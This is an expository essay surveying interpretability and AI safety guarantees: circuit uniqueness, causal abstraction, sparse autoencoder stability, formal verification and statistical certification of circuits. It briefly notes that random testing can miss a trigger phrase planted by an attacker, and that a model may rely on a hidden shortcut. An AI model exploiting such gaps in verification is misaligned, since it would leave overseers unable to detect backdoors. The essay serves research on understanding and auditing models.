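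He and colleagues found cases where the smallest explanation was unique. They studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate at completing sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. The researchers copied the output of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and called a set of heads sufficient if this changed the answer as intended more than 90 per cent of the time. In each of the five models, exactly one pair out of 144 heads was sufficient. GPT-2 small needed three heads. With a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five models needed two heads and others three, so a circuit found in one model may not match the circuit in another, even after the same training.

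Explanations can differ without contradicting each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so it cannot be unique. For example, "this program sorts a list" and a description of each swap can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that contradict each other.

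They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model and has found one way that works. But an auditor who wants to rule out any other source of a dangerous behaviour needs more, because a circuit the explanation missed could still produce it.

### Any algorithm in any network

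Researchers who claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm often rely on causal abstraction. They map the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, then check that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, this check can succeed for any algorithm that solves the task.

The theorem has five assumptions:

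- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs give different vectors at every layer.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each vector then identifies its input, a complicated mapping can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm itself regardless of what the network does, and choose a vector that makes the network give the required answer.

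Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings for Pythia language models, using sentences such as one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. The proposed algorithm finds the order in which the names appear, then selects the right one. With a complicated mapping, the interventions agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly even in untrained networks with random weights. With linear mappings, they agreed almost perfectly only in the fully trained model.

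The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied through generalisation and prediction. But Sutter and colleagues measured agreement on held-out examples, and the untrained networks still passed, so success on more sentences of the same kind is not enough. A better safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a random network, much as a control task repeats a probe on random labels.

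Researchers can also allow only linear mappings, but then they need a reason to believe the network stores the concept linearly. In their circuit experiments, He and colleagues copied whole attention heads, so they did not fit a mapping. They therefore claim only that certain heads are enough to change the answer, whatever algorithm those heads carry out.

### One model, different dictionaries

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same vectors from the same model, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

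Only 30 per cent of features were shared between runs for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and a dictionary of 131,000 features, compared with 42 per cent for Pythia-160M and a dictionary of about 33,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses patterns that another would find. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

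Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that better design choices can make features much more consistent, and they want researchers to report consistency routinely. They report a score of 0.80 between runs on a language model. This score is an average over all matched features, so it is not directly comparable with the share of features that passes a threshold.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear from one run to the next. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, but most features either returned nearly every time or almost never did. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broad topics, and unstable ones to fragments of words or punctuation.

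Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the vector space in every run, though the autoencoders seem to have divided that region into different features each time. A developer can therefore have more confidence in the region than in the name given to a single unstable feature.

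### Methods that state when they work

Even when two autoencoders learn the same dictionary, they can describe the same vector differently. Suppose the dictionary has three directions: "medicine" at (1, 0), "law" at (0, 1) and "medical law" at (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) is then

2 × medicine + 1 × law

and also

1 × medicine + 1.41 × medical law.

Each description is exact and uses two features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this kind of ambiguity can arise in an autoencoder no matter how stable its dictionary is.

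They also give conditions that prevent it. The most important is that combining features roughly preserves length. If z lists the amounts of each feature and D is the dictionary,

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

must hold, with a small δ, for the combinations of features that occur in pairs of real inputs. In the example, the difference between the two descriptions is z = (1, 1, −1.41). Its squared length is 4, but the three features cancel out and Dz is zero, so the condition fails. If it holds, the reconstruction is accurate and features appear in varied enough combinations, then any two runs must give nearly the same dictionary and descriptions.

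Nelson and colleagues changed the standard autoencoder, TopK, in three stages. They allowed negative amounts, added a penalty that favours the length condition, and gave the network several steps to find each description. The table shows the overlap between runs, which is the number of features active in both descriptions of an input divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, a vision model |
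|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Length penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Several steps added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than the standard method on real models. Nelson and colleagues suspect this is because training does not find the best solution. A developer could not have predicted the results on Pythia from the theorem or the artificial data.

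Other theorems rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) limits the number of features in each example and requires their directions to be nearly perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be recovered fully and uniquely when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) requires, for classifiers with at most k active factors, that every set of 2k or fewer columns of the mixing matrix be linearly independent. The three directions in the example meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since any three directions in a plane are dependent.

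Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to link a model's vectors to human concepts directly. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generated the text, and that each concept has a fixed list of possible values. Under three conditions, they prove that a language model's final vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A × [log P(concept 1 | x), log P(concept 2 | x), …] + b,

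where x is the text so far, A is a matrix and b is a constant. Each entry of the vector is thus a weighted sum of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities.

One condition is the diversity condition that Roeder and colleagues used for models with equal predictions. Another is that the text almost completely determines the concepts, which fails for a sentence where "bank" is ambiguous. The last is that changing the next token barely affects the probabilities of the concepts.

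Recovering the concepts requires undoing the mixing. There are usually many solutions, because there are more concepts than entries in the vector, so Liu and colleagues look for one in which few concepts are active. They apply the sparsity penalty to quantities that behave like probabilities instead of to the logarithms, because a logarithm equal to 0 corresponds to a probability of 1 and so means that a concept is certainly present, whereas a zero in a sparse autoencoder means that a feature is absent.

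In tests on 27 contrasts between texts that differ in one concept, features from the best version of the method correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from labelled examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. But the estimates also rely on the theorem, so these correlations do not independently confirm the theorem. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the method often did better than sparse autoencoders, but not by a statistically significant margin.

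### Guarantees from theorems

Liu and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues, and others who prove recovery theorems want guarantees that hold under stated assumptions. Their case has this form:

1. If the data and the model meet certain conditions, a method recovers the same features every time or, in stronger theorems, the true ones.
2. This model and its data meet those conditions.
3. Therefore, the features recovered from this model are stable, or true.

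The dispute concerns the second premise. Nelson and colleagues can estimate their length condition on a trained autoencoder, which is an advantage. Liu and colleagues concede that limited data and imperfect training often violate the ideal conditions. Nobody can check whether a fixed list of human concepts generated the web, so Nelson and colleagues claim only that runs should agree. Even when a condition almost holds, the result it guarantees may be far from true. For example, models with very different representations can make nearly equal predictions.

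### Guarantees from outside the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach, which adds three explicit parts around an AI system without changing the network's representations. A world model, here a mathematical description that people can examine, predicts the effects of actions. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier searches for a proof that the system's actions meet the specification, or for an upper limit on the probability that they do not.

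Consider an insulin pump controlled by a neural network. The specification says that blood sugar must stay above a certain level, and the verifier blocks any dose for which it cannot prove this. The network could have learned a shortcut, or have no concept of blood sugar at all, and the protection would still work. The argument is:

1. The verifier proves that, in the world model, the system's actions meet the specification with a stated probability.
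2. The world model describes the real effects of those actions accurately enough.
3. The specification covers the harms that people want to prevent.
4. Therefore, the system is safe in practice with about that probability.

Critics dispute the second and third premises. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that sufficiently detailed models of something like the human body are infeasible. The pump's equations may leave out a fever or a displaced needle. A chatbot is even harder to verify, because nobody has equations for how a conversation affects a person, and a rule against misleading people would need a definition of "misleading".

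A supporter can answer that people can inspect and correct an explicit model line by line, unlike a network's weights. This argument is persuasive for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, but it helps much less with general language models, which learn the most from mixed data.

### Guarantees from tests

Many engineers would settle for statistical evidence. He and colleagues extend this approach from a model's behaviour to its internal mechanisms, and propose that researchers register a claim and its cost before testing it, as they do for clinical trials. For a finished product, the reasoning is:

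1. Tests on a random sample can limit how often a system fails, with a known risk of error.
2. The cases it meets in use will come from the same population as the sample.
3. A low enough failure rate justifies using it, as it does for medicines and machine parts.
4. Therefore, good test results can justify using the model.

If a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, because a model that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. A model with a failure rate just below that limit could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

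For claims about mechanisms, He and colleagues prove that the average number of experiments needed is at least

log(1/α) / D,

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim and D is the information that each experiment gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that copying a certain set of heads works more than 90 per cent of the time, and α is 0.05. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the minimum is about 180 experiments. If it is 91 per cent, the minimum is about 5,200.

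When D is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks that give identical outputs after a set delay, although one has feedback between its units and the other passes information only forwards. Testing outputs at that delay can never tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

They then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and certified 220. The common practice of measuring success on a batch of prompts and taking the result as the answer was much less reliable. With 100 prompts, a claim that was false by half a percentage point still passed 38 per cent of the time.

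Critics of this approach mainly dispute the second premise. The circuits are certified only for prompts drawn from three kinds of task. A random sample of ordinary requests would almost certainly miss a trigger phrase planted by an attacker. Some would also reject the third premise for very dangerous systems, because a single failure could do so much harm that even the lowest failure rate testing can measure would be too high.

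### Can anyone specify the concepts?

The remaining position is that a guarantee about human concepts has no clear target. Its roots are older than neural networks. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to everything people call a game, and that people use the word perfectly well without a definition. Applied to learned representations, the argument is:

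1. To guarantee that a representation matches a human concept, someone must first specify what the concept covers.
2. For many important concepts, such as harm or honesty, nobody can do this completely.
3. Therefore, nobody can guarantee that a representation matches those concepts.

One could dispute the first premise, since a developer might guarantee, without defining the concept, that a model agrees with a panel of people in, say, 95 per cent of cases. But the target would then depend on the panel and the cases it was shown. Even for visible traits, the labels for a bird species did not always match the labels for individual pictures.

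The second premise is more plausible for "harm" than for "allergic to penicillin", which doctors can define and test. It is also possible to make firm claims about the clear cases of a vague concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats "computational model" as a concept without sharp boundaries, and still gives exact definitions for the relation between two such models. So the argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible case of a vague concept, but not narrower guarantees.

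### Three kinds of evidence about one model

The hospital's model shows how much each kind of evidence would allow a developer to say. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | What the developer may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem: equal predictions imply linearly related final vectors | If a second training run gives exactly the same predictions and the diversity condition holds, a linear probe for allergy can be converted to work on it | Whether the probe reads allergy or something that accompanies it |
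| Test: the model warns about all of 3,000 randomly chosen allergic patients | With 95 per cent confidence, it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such patients at this hospital | How it does at other hospitals, and why it works here |
| Inspection: copying five components from allergic patients' notes into other notes produces a warning in 970 of 1,000 cases | These components are enough to produce a warning in more than 95 per cent of such notes | What the components respond to, and whether others could do the same |

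Suppose that this hospital prints "ALERT" at the top of every allergic patient's notes. A model that had learned only to look for that word could produce all three results. The developer could test for this by adding the word to the notes of patients without allergies and deleting it from the notes of patients who have them. If the model then gave warnings only when the word was present, the developer would know that it was unsafe for a hospital that does not print the word, before it missed an allergy there. But the developer would first have to suspect that the model relied on the word, and none of the three results gives a reason to suspect that.
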